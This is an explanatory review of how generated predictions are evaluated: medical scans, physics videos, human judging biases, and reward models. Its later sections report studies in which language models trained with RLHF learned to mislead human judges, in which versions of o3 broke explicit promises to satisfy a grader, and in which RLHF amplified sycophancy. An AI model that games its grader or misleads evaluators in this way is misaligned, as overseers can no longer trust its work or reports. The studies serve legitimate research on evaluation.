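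The training method rewards the program for matching the target set, even when that means adding or removing tumours. Suppose 20% of the input scans show a tumour, but 60% of the real scans of the target type do. To match the target set, the program has to add tumours to the scans of at least 40% of patients. If no scan in the target set shows a tumour, it has to erase every one. FID would improve in both cases, because it also compares sets of images. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly.

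Later work found ways to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes training on matched pairs of images as more stable, though some invented features probably remained. It suggests adding a penalty for errors inside areas marked as tumours. An evaluator can do the equivalent by comparing the lesions in the predicted and real scans and reporting how many the program invented and how many it missed.

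### Physics-IQ

Predicted videos are easier to check than predicted brain scans, because researchers can stage the event and record the true outcome within seconds. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 physical events for a test called Physics-IQ, such as a rubber duck interrupting a row of falling dominoes. They staged each event twice and filmed it from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model is given the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip if it works from a single image, and generates the next five seconds. Most models are also given a written description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome.

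To compare the generated video with the recording, a program marks every pixel where something moves in each. The first score is the area where both videos show movement, divided by the area where at least one does. If the real ball and the generated ball each cross 100 pixels, and 50 of those are the same, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The second score makes the same comparison frame by frame, so the timing has to match too. The third accounts for how much movement there is at each place, and the fourth is the squared error of the pixels. Two real takes of the same event reach only 0.678 on the first score, so Motamed and colleagues set the scale to give a second real take 100.

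The best of the eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, but its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video, was asked to pick the generated video from each pair. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86.9% for the least realistic model. A video by another model, Runway Gen 3, shows how a video can look real but score poorly. Every frame looks good, but as a burning match goes down into a glass of water and the flame touches the surface, a candle appears and the match lights it.

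Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.4. The result shows that a realistic model can be bad at physics, but not that the two are unrelated. Sora also scored low partly because it often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which has little to do with physics.

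### Newer models and a corrected test

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the test itself. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the formula. The original divides a model's average by the average for second takes. The new score compares each video with its own second take:

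score = ¼ [min(1, r₄/v₄) + min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃)]

Here v₁ to v₃ are the model's three movement scores, v₄ is its squared error, and r₁ to r₄ are the same measures for the second take. The squared error term is inverted because a lower error is better. Rädsch and colleagues then tested six newer models, each working from a single image, and multiplied the scores by 100.

| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
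|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The best single-image model in 2025 scored 22.8 on the original test, so models have improved. But the ranking depends on the details of the test. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and removing the irrelevant movement lowered its score more than any other model's. Sora 2 gained the most, mainly because the new descriptions stopped much of its camera movement.

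Sora 2's scores also depended on when it was tested. With the original descriptions, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, higher than any model in the table, but 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. A result for a commercial model should therefore include the test date.

Both versions compare a model's output with one recording. The second take allows for small variations, but a generated video can show a different outcome that was equally possible. If a balanced stick fell to the left in both takes, a generated video in which it fell to the right would score badly.

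### Letting an agent act on the video

Another test of a predicted video is whether it helps someone make a decision. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated robots. An agent proposes several plans, and a video model generates what the agent would see if it carried out each one. The agent chooses the plan with the best predicted result, acts on it in the simulator, looks again and repeats the process. The table gives success rates for agents that used the same vision-language model to plan.

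| Task | Without a video model | With the best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Go to the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The gain with the robot arm is 4 successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view.

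They also rated the videos' appearance with two programs trained to match human preferences, and found that attractive videos did not guarantee success. Success in the first task rose with what they call controllability, a measure of accuracy based on how closely the predicted views matched the views the agent actually got. Training on examples of actions and their results raised Wan 2.1's success rate in the first task from 58.3% to 62.6%. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly found that two commercial models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, had the highest visual scores but showed limited improvement on measures specific to robots.

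Success rates are an imperfect measure of prediction because they also depend on the agent and the task. An agent can fail despite a good video because its planner is weak, or succeed despite a bad one because the task is easy. Developers can avoid some of this problem by checking whether a robot's control program succeeds as often in generated video as in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) made this comparison for 12 combinations of control program and task. Success rates in its generated video had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other video models.

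A high correlation still leaves room for bias. Before *ProWorld*'s training included examples of failure, the line that best fitted the results was

predicted success = 0.76 × real success + 18.41

with both in per cent. On this line, a control program that always failed in reality would succeed about 18% of the time in the generated videos. Adding failures to the training data reduced that to about 11%. The cause resembles that of the invented tumours, in that a model which has seen too few failures tends to show successes.

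### When better-looking models also predict better

In many comparisons, scores for image similarity and regional volumes improve together. *Brain Latent Progression* (2025) introduced BrLP, a program that predicts a later brain scan from an earlier one and the person's age, sex and cognitive status. It was tested on follow-up scans taken an average of 4.3 years later. Adding a forecast of regional volumes and averaging 64 outputs raised its SSIM from 0.892 to 0.914 and cut the error for the ventricles by a third. *Multimodal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion Models for Spatiotemporal Brain MRI Forecasting* (2026) presented a program that raised SSIM by 0.9% and cut squared error by 20% compared with BrLP. It also cut the volume errors by 7.7% for the hippocampus and 28.5% for the ventricles.

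In these cases, whole-image accuracy improved along with regional accuracy, but realism can improve at the same time. When Feng and colleagues switched their program from predicting the whole later scan to predicting the change, its FID fell from 44.38 to 13.92 and its score for the change rose from 0.763 to 0.821. A bad program can improve in both realism and accuracy because it is far from the limit where the two conflict. A clearer image may also directly improve the measurement, since segmentation software has to find the edge of the hippocampus to calculate its volume.

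The agreement is less reliable when the programs compared have different designs. In BrLP's comparison, DaniNet had a much lower SSIM than another program, CounterSynth (0.623 against 0.824), but a smaller error for the ventricles and less than a third of the error for the thalamus. CounterSynth had the smaller error for the amygdala.

Feng and colleagues' results for eight programs are mixed on whether more realistic programs predict the change better. The researchers calculated FID twice, once with features from a network trained on videos and once with features from their own brain-scan classifier. The more realistic programs tended to predict the change better when FID used the video network's features, with a rank correlation of about 0.40. The correlation was about −0.14 when FID used the classifier's features. With only eight programs, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

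## Collecting judgments from human evaluators

An automatic score misses whatever its designers did not think to measure, so researchers also ask people to judge predictions. A person will notice, for example, when a candle appears from nowhere. But people who can't see the actual outcome tend to favour the prediction that best fits what they already imagine. Psychologists have measured this tendency since the 1970s.

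### Added detail

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a survey of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

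The longer forecast can't be more probable, because relations are suspended in every future where both events happen. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). A test on 245 students found the same pattern. They put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

These experiments apply to written predictions, such as a language model's account of how a crisis will unfold. They don't show that any one forecaster was inconsistent, since each person saw only one version. The invasion may have reminded people of a route to a diplomatic break they would otherwise have overlooked. Either way, an evaluator who collects such estimates will rate the more detailed forecast too highly relative to the plain one.

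Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem suggests that people asked about probability may judge resemblance instead. In the problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". In related tests, some students ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, and others ranked them by how closely she resembled the typical member of each group. The correlation between the two groups' average ranks was 0.98.

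Medical knowledge didn't keep doctors from judging two symptoms together more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. For a blood clot in the lung, for example, they ranked partial paralysis with breathlessness above partial paralysis alone.

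Psychologists have replicated the Linda result many times but still dispute its cause. Some argue that people who see both options read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". When Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the "bank teller" option, 57% of people still made the error. The objection also doesn't apply to the forecasters in Istanbul, who never saw the two versions together. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities greatly reduces the error, so an evaluator might ask, "Of 100 boys with this childhood photograph, how many would grow up to have this chin?"

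The argument applies less neatly to pictures, because viewers can recognise a face that is wrong in places. A detail that is probably right may still help them, even though each added detail lowers the chance that the whole picture is right. If each detail independently has an 80% chance of being right, a sketch with three details has a 51% chance of getting them all right, and one with ten has an 11% chance. The danger is that viewers will trust the whole picture more because it has more detail.

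### Photographs that prove nothing

In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and gave them about three seconds to judge a claim, which was "This famous person is alive" for some students and "This famous person is dead" for others. Half of the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which didn't reveal the answer. In tests on 92 students in New Zealand and 48 in Canada, photographs of unfamiliar celebrities made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim.

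A short written description of the photograph had a similar effect on another 54 students, so trust in cameras can't fully explain the effect. According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a related picture makes a claim easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Claims about celebrities and trivia concern present facts, so results about them apply to predictions only by analogy. *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future* (Newman, Azad and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with forecasts. People judged whether the price of a commodity such as manganese was likely to be higher, or lower, three months later. A photograph of the commodity raised the share of "true" answers by 5 percentage points among 81 students and by 7 among another 76. In an online test with 184 people, which also included forecasts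 for three weeks ahead, a photograph raised belief in price rises by 8 points and had almost no effect on belief in price falls. The researchers suspect that photographs mainly make forecasts more believable when people see them as positive.

Even this experiment differs from judging a generated face or scan, because a photograph of manganese does not show its future price. A generated picture is the prediction itself, and it also makes that prediction easy to imagine. If the same bias applies, people may more readily believe a scan that shows a tumour shrinking than one that shows it growing, but these experiments did not test that.

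Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) replicated it several times in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, but it disappeared when each person saw either only claims with related photographs or only claims without photographs. Mixing illustrated and unillustrated predictions in one session may therefore lead evaluators to prefer the illustrated ones.

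### Generated faces that look more real than real ones

People can also be wrong about realism itself. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 white American adults 50 real faces and 50 generated ones, all of white people, and asked which were human. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. The generator, StyleGAN2, was trained mostly on white faces, and the researchers suggest that its white faces look especially real because they are close to the average. When they re-analysed an earlier experiment, they found a similar gap for white faces but none for other faces.

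Participants who made more mistakes about generated faces tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.39, so giving confident judges extra weight would have made the result worse.

Miller and colleagues' experiment used the same white faces as the earlier one, so it replicates the result with new judges but not with new pictures. It tested an older generator, and nobody judged a prediction, so it applies to predictions only by analogy. It still gives evaluators a reason to include real photographs among the pictures that judges rate for realism, because a real photograph of a missing child as an adult could be rated less realistic than a generated face that looks more typical.

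### Enhanced images as evidence

Mistaking a clear picture for a correct one has consequences when people use AI to "enhance" a picture of a real event. After the shooting in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, the invented face of the masked immigration agent circulated with a name of unclear origin. One of the wrongly accused men, whose Facebook page came under attack, told a local newspaper that he didn't live in Minnesota or work for the agency. He also had 20 inches of hair, according to NPR, so his attackers probably went by the name without comparing faces. The experiments with photographs suggest that having a face to attach to the name made the accusation easier to believe, though nobody has measured how much the picture contributed.

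Goldin (2026) reported in *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, a fact check for the Associated Press, that people also shared photographs wrongly said to show the victim. Later that month, immigration agents shot a man in the same city, and an AI-enhanced still from a video of the shooting spread widely. Full Fact pointed out in *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) that one agent in the still had no head or hands and that a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. Viewers who glance at a picture may therefore miss even errors they could spot without knowing what really happened.

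A court looks at such pictures more slowly. In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to show the jury an AI-enhanced version of a bystander's phone video to support a claim of self-defence. A filmmaker without forensic training had made it with Topaz Labs software. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the prosecution's video analyst testified that the software had added about 16 times as many pixels as the original had and that some objects had changed shape and colour. He contrasted it with older enlargement methods that other analysts can reproduce. The simplest, nearest neighbour, repeats existing pixels, so the picture stays blocky but gains no invented edges.

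On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. In his order, which the US federal judiciary's Evidence Rules Committee (2025) quotes, he wrote that the defence expert "did not know what videos the AI-enhancement models are 'trained' on". He also wrote that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He excluded the video because it failed the state's reliability test for expert evidence, and also because its risk of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighed its value as proof. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reported that both sides had to use the original video.

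Comparing the enhanced version with the original could reveal a shape that the software had altered, but it couldn't confirm an edge that was too blurred to see in the original.

A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would close a gap by holding AI output offered without a human expert to the same reliability standards as expert testimony, according to LexBlog's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). Those standards include sufficient data and reliable methods. The gap didn't arise in this case because Puloka's lawyers called an expert, but he couldn't explain how the software worked.

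### Trained examiners and age gaps

Showing judges the true outcome removes much of the guesswork, but they can still misjudge whether two pictures show the same person. The largest test of this with children is Michalski, Heyer and Semmler's *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* (2019). They recruited 120 people who compare faces for a government agency and were trained as reviewers, a less specialised role than forensic examiner. Each saw 198 pairs of passport-style photographs and said whether both showed the same child. The younger face in each pair was aged 0 to 17, and the gap between the photographs was up to ten years.

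| Pairs | Correct answers | Range across ages and gaps | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same child | 87.0% | 65.0% to 98.3% | 76.6% |
| Different children | 76.7% | 45.0% to 98.3% | 74.6% |

(The paper's discussion gives 89.87% for the same child, but only the lower figure fits its overall accuracy of 81.8%.)

A longer gap made the practitioners worse at rejecting strangers but had no significant effect on how often they recognised the same child. Michalski and colleagues suggest that people excuse more differences over a longer gap because they allow for more change. The practitioners also mostly see matching pairs at work, which may make "same" their default answer. Infants were difficult even when the photographs were less than a year apart, with overall accuracy of only 71% when the younger child was under a year old.

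These figures limit what we can learn about a prediction from a panel. Suppose 40% of judges say that a predicted face and a real photograph show the same child. If the judges performed like these practitioners, 23% would have said so about a similar-looking stranger and 87% about another photograph of the same child. The prediction's 40% would then be only about a quarter of the way from the stranger's rate to the child's.

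The error rates matter even more in a search. If one in 100 pairs showed the same child, fewer than 4% of the practitioners' "same" answers would be right. That percentage would probably be higher in an ordinary crowd, because the study used strangers chosen to look alike. Panels may also do better when the target is an adult. In an earlier study that Michalski and colleagues cite, practitioners correctly judged 92% of adult pairs and 74% of child pairs.

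### Running the panel

An evaluator can limit these problems by asking judges to match the predicted face to a photograph instead of rating how much it resembles the target. Each judge sees the predicted face above photographs of six people of the target age and chooses the person it shows. A well-drawn face scores higher only if the drawing helps judges tell the target from the other five people.

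Guessing among m photographs succeeds 1/m of the time, so the earlier correction for two photographs becomes

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

where p is the share of correct choices and k is the share of people whom judges truly recognised. With six photographs, 50% correct means that k is 40%, not zero as with two. The evaluator should add a separate set of trials that sometimes leave out the target and let judges answer "none of these", because forced choices can't show how often a picture leads people to accept a stranger.

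To choose foils, Michalski and colleagues used a recognition program to search a database of several million photographs for the strangers most similar to each child, then took the highest-scoring one that passed checks on image quality and general appearance. If an evaluator chooses all five foils for their resemblance to the target, the target may become the most typical face of the six. To check for this, the evaluator can show the six photographs to people who haven't seen the prediction and ask them to guess which one is the target. If they choose the target much more often than one time in six, the set needs new foils.

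#### Hiding the source

Judges should not know whether a picture came from a program, an artist or a camera, since they may trust one source more than another. They also should not see the childhood photograph beside the prediction, because they could match the child directly to the adult and ignore the prediction. The evaluator can give all the pictures the same crop, size and background, but some differences will remain, so judges should guess at the end where each picture came from. If they usually guess correctly, the evaluator should report that the source was not effectively hidden.

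A second group of judges should do the same task with the last known photograph (the no-change baseline) in place of the prediction. A third group should get a current photograph other than the one in the line-up.

#### Checking confidence

After each choice, judges state the probability that they are right, so that the evaluator can check their calibration. Michalski and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten.

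An average over all answers can hide poor calibration. For pairs of different children, the practitioners' average confidence was within about two points of their accuracy. But when the gap exceeded seven years, their accuracy fell and their confidence hardly changed. An evaluator should therefore check calibration separately for each starting age and gap before giving confident judges more weight.

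#### Comparing realism with accuracy

One group of people should rate realism and another should rate accuracy, because when the same people judge both, one impression can influence the other. This may have happened in the MYSTIQUE study of face swapping. The realism raters should see the predictions mixed with real photographs and should not learn who the targets are.

The evaluator then has two numbers for each picture, its average realism rating and the share of judges who matched it correctly, and can report the correlation between them. Estimating this correlation precisely takes many pictures. If the true correlation is zero, the measured one could easily fall anywhere between about −0.28 and 0.28 with 50 pictures, or between about −0.10 and 0.10 with 400.

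The evaluator should also calculate the correlation between realism and accuracy separately for each program. If a new program's pictures are both more realistic and more accurate than an old one's, pooling the two sets will produce a positive correlation, even if the new program's more realistic pictures are no more accurate than its others. In that case, a detective with a single picture from the new program couldn't use its realism to judge whether to trust it.

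To test plausibility directly, another group of judges can look at the childhood photograph and two predictions, and choose the one they think is closer to the adult face, which they have not seen. The evaluator counts how often they choose the prediction that let the matching panel recognise the target more often. A result near 50% would mean that their preferences contain almost no information about accuracy, so a reward model trained on them would learn little about accuracy.

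## Training reward models to favour correct predictions

A panel can judge a few hundred faces, but training a generator may take millions of judgements. Developers therefore use a reward model trained on people's choices. If those people couldn't see the outcome, the reward model's scores mostly measure plausibility.

### Fitting scores to people's choices

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier formula in which the chance that a labeller prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B). The developer starts with a network that gives arbitrary scores and adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising

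loss = Σ ln(1 + e^−(r(W) − r(L)))

where W is the output the labeller picked in each pair and L is the one the labeller rejected. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. If 90% of labellers prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when A leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. The gap in scores therefore records how often people made a choice, whatever their reason for making it.

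The choice of loss function has little effect on whether a reward model favours correct predictions, and the labels matter much more. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) compared the pairwise loss with one that classifies each video as good or bad, and the average accuracy differed by only 0.2%.

### Labels that agree with the truth 51.6% of the time

Suppose labellers compare two predictions of a child's adult face without seeing the adult. They pick the more realistic one 90% of the time, and the more realistic one is closer to the truth in 52% of pairs. If their slips have nothing to do with accuracy, they pick the closer face when they follow realism and realism is right, or when they slip and realism is wrong:

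0.90 × 0.52 + 0.10 × 0.48 = 0.516

A reward model that reproduced every label would therefore choose the more accurate face in 51.6% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With enough labels, the model would learn to ignore the slips and always choose the more realistic face, but this would raise its accuracy only to 52%.

The developer could easily miss the problem, because reward models are usually tested on new labels from the same sort of people, and this one would predict 90% of them correctly. Showing that 51.6% differs from 50% would take about 3,900 pairs with known outcomes.

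### Choosing the most convincing of sixteen

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several outputs. To see what this does to accuracy, we can assume that realism and accuracy both follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. The more realistic of two outputs is then also the more accurate with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

which equals 0.52 when ρ is about 0.063. The most realistic of sixteen outputs is on average 1.77 standard deviations more realistic than a typical one, but only 0.063 × 1.77 = 0.11 standard deviations more accurate. A judge that could rank the outputs by accuracy would gain the full 1.77. The most convincing face is the most accurate of the sixteen about one time in 13, compared with one in 16 for a face picked at random.

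Training the generator on the reward has a similar effect. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator, and β sets the weight of that penalty. In the ideal result, each output's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose half of a generator's faces have a crisp jawline and half a softer one, and the reward model scores the crisp ones 2.2 points higher. With β at 1, the odds of a crisp jaw rise ninefold, so 90% of the faces have one. With β at 0.5, the odds rise 81-fold and almost 99% have one, even though the generator has learned nothing about any child's jaw.

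*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process in language models. If labellers prefer answers that agree with a user's false premise, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training then makes the language model agree more often.

The 52% may also change during training. Near the limit that Blau and Michaeli proved, more realism reduces accuracy, so a reward that helped a poor generator at the start could make it less accurate later, even as the scores continue to rise.

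### Approval without correctness

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward derived from people's judgements. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In APPS, a model wrote a short program.

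Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of arguments for such answers and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people checked the programs.

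| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than chance after training. Reduced effort does not explain this, since the judges who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on them after training and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

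In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed how much this proves. They found that neither reward model for the story task received the story. The language model got only the opening, which was not enough to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. When they gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised correctness from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the tests on people or the other two cases.

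The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it strengthens the case against judging predictions without being able to check them. Chandna and colleagues regard the missing story as a bug, which a developer can fix by supplying the story. But a labeller who compares two predictions of a missing toddler's adult face is always in the position of a judge without the story, because they can't check either prediction against the real face.

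### Video judges tested against known answers

With videos, researchers can check whether a judge picks the output closest to what happened. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated sixteen continuations for each clip in Physics-IQ, the test based on filmed physical events, and had different judges choose one. Two judges were vision-language models, which can answer questions about videos. The researchers asked both whether the video was physically plausible. The third judge, WMReward, uses V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict features of hidden parts of videos. WMReward gives a high score when the generated frames resemble what V-JEPA 2 predicted from the frames before them.

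| Generator and input | No selection | Qwen2.5-VL picks | Qwen3-VL picks | WMReward picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM, from an image | 27.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| MAGI-1, from an image | 29.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan 2.2, from an image | 38.3 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2, from an image | 42.3 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| MAGI-1, from a video | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

Choosing the video that the vision-language models rated most plausible changed the score by between −4.8 and +0.8 points, so it was about as good as choosing at random, or worse. Choosing with WMReward added 4.1 to 6.8 points. WMReward had no access to the clip's true outcome either, but it had learned what tends to happen next from videos instead of from people's ratings.

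The improvement takes a lot of computation. MAGI-1 needs 266 seconds on eight graphics processors to generate one video, so sixteen videos take about 71 minutes if the program makes them one after another.

Part of the problem with ordinary judges is that visual quality and correctness are usually correlated. *PhysVidBench* (2025) points out that stronger generators make sharper videos with fewer obvious physical mistakes, so a judge trained on ratings can learn to reward sharpness instead of correctness.

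Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, cut generated videos into six segments and reordered them, so that events happened in the wrong order but every frame looked as good as before. Reward models therefore could not pick the better video by the quality of its frames. People always preferred the original. The best of nine reward models, VideoReward, chose it 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine did no better than chance, partly because ties counted as wrong. When the worse video instead came from a weaker generator, the best reward model was right 89.6% of the time.

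Ordinary tests of reward models don't reveal this weakness. Li and colleagues found that rankings on five published benchmarks did not predict which models would detect the wrong order. In one of those benchmarks, the names of the two generators alone were enough to predict 74.1% of people's preferences between videos.

Judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *TRAVL* (2025), the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT correctly judged only 3.3% of 150 impossible videos because it tended to call everything plausible. *PhyDetEx* (2025) reports the same tendency in several other models and attributes it to a shortage of impossible videos in their training data.

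By contrast, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, tested a judge trained specifically to rate physics, and it passed only 23.6% of real recordings, compared with 13.9% of generated ones. For books sliding down a slope, it rated 82.8% of generated videos as obeying the rules, but only 40.0% of real ones.

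More human labels might not fix this. Tragoudaras and colleagues asked three people to rate the physical plausibility of generated videos. For the 42 usable videos, the ratings correlated at 0.77 with how well the motion fitted the equations for that kind of event, but did not correlate significantly with whether quantities that should stay constant, such as energy, did so. A reward model fitted to those ratings would be unlikely to penalise a ball that gained energy without a source.

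Most of these judges are small or outdated. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on videos of robots, but compared their scores with human ratings. Close agreement with those ratings would not show that a judge can recognise the correct outcome.

### Models that follow the grader

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, which can be enough to make a generator exploit a judge's mistakes. A language model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

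They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader affected its behaviour much more after further training.

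The experiment gives developers a reason not to rely on adding checks to a judge one fault at a time, although it did not involve predictions and nobody has shown that an image generator does anything similar. A language model trained to forecast might learn which faults the judge checks for and keep making the others. If the reward depends on the true outcome, satisfying the grader means predicting correctly, at least where the model expects to be checked.

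### Rewards from resolved outcomes

For forecasts of public events, developers can compute the reward from the outcome instead of using a reward model. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to state the probability of an event. The reward was the negative Brier score, calculated once the result was known.

Developers can train models on events that have already resolved instead of waiting for new ones. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label*, giving the model only information from before each event resolved. Training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is from the same family and has seven times as many parameters.

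*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work achieved smaller gains of 5 to 10%. It also warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% if training continues for too long, and suggests stopping early.

A proper scoring rule should prevent such drift, but *AlphaBet* (2026) cautions that the training method may not preserve the rule's incentives. Rescaling the rewards, for example, can remove them. A common method called GRPO generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model gives two forecasts, 70% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast has the higher reward, and rescaling turns the two rewards into +1 and −1. If it doesn't happen, the signs are reversed.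 The overconfident 100% forecast therefore gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the honest 70% forecast gets −0.4. Without the division, the honest forecast would have the higher average reward.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that scoring rules with the same ideal answer can still teach a model different things when data are limited. If an event happens after forecasts of 1% and 10%, the Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, which are fairly close. The logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the logarithmic rule penalises near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong.

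For faces and scans, the closest equivalent is to have the generator produce several candidates and reward the set with the negative of its energy score. Rewarding a single image for low squared error would train the generator to produce blurry images, and rewarding only the best of ten candidates would train it to make the ten as varied as possible.

### Late, noisy and lucky outcomes

The most obvious objection is that outcomes arrive too late. Developers can avoid much of the delay by training on past cases, such as childhood photographs of people who are now adults. But this brings back the risk of leakage, and old photographs may not represent today's children. Forecasters of public events can also use prediction market prices, which are available immediately. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe this as trading variance for bias. Prices vary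 less than yes-or-no results, but a model trained on them will also learn the traders' mistakes.

Outcomes are also noisy. Tragoudaras and colleagues used measures from Physics-IQ to compare pairs of real recordings of the same kind of event, started in slightly different ways. For a thrown object, the frame-by-frame overlap was only 0.010, where 1 is a perfect match. A reward based on one recording would therefore penalize a video with correct physics. Using several recordings helps, as does giving the generator enough frames to infer the object's speed.

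Random errors in the outcomes mostly cancel out over many training cases, but systematic errors, such as those caused by the sharper cameras used for the later photographs, do not.

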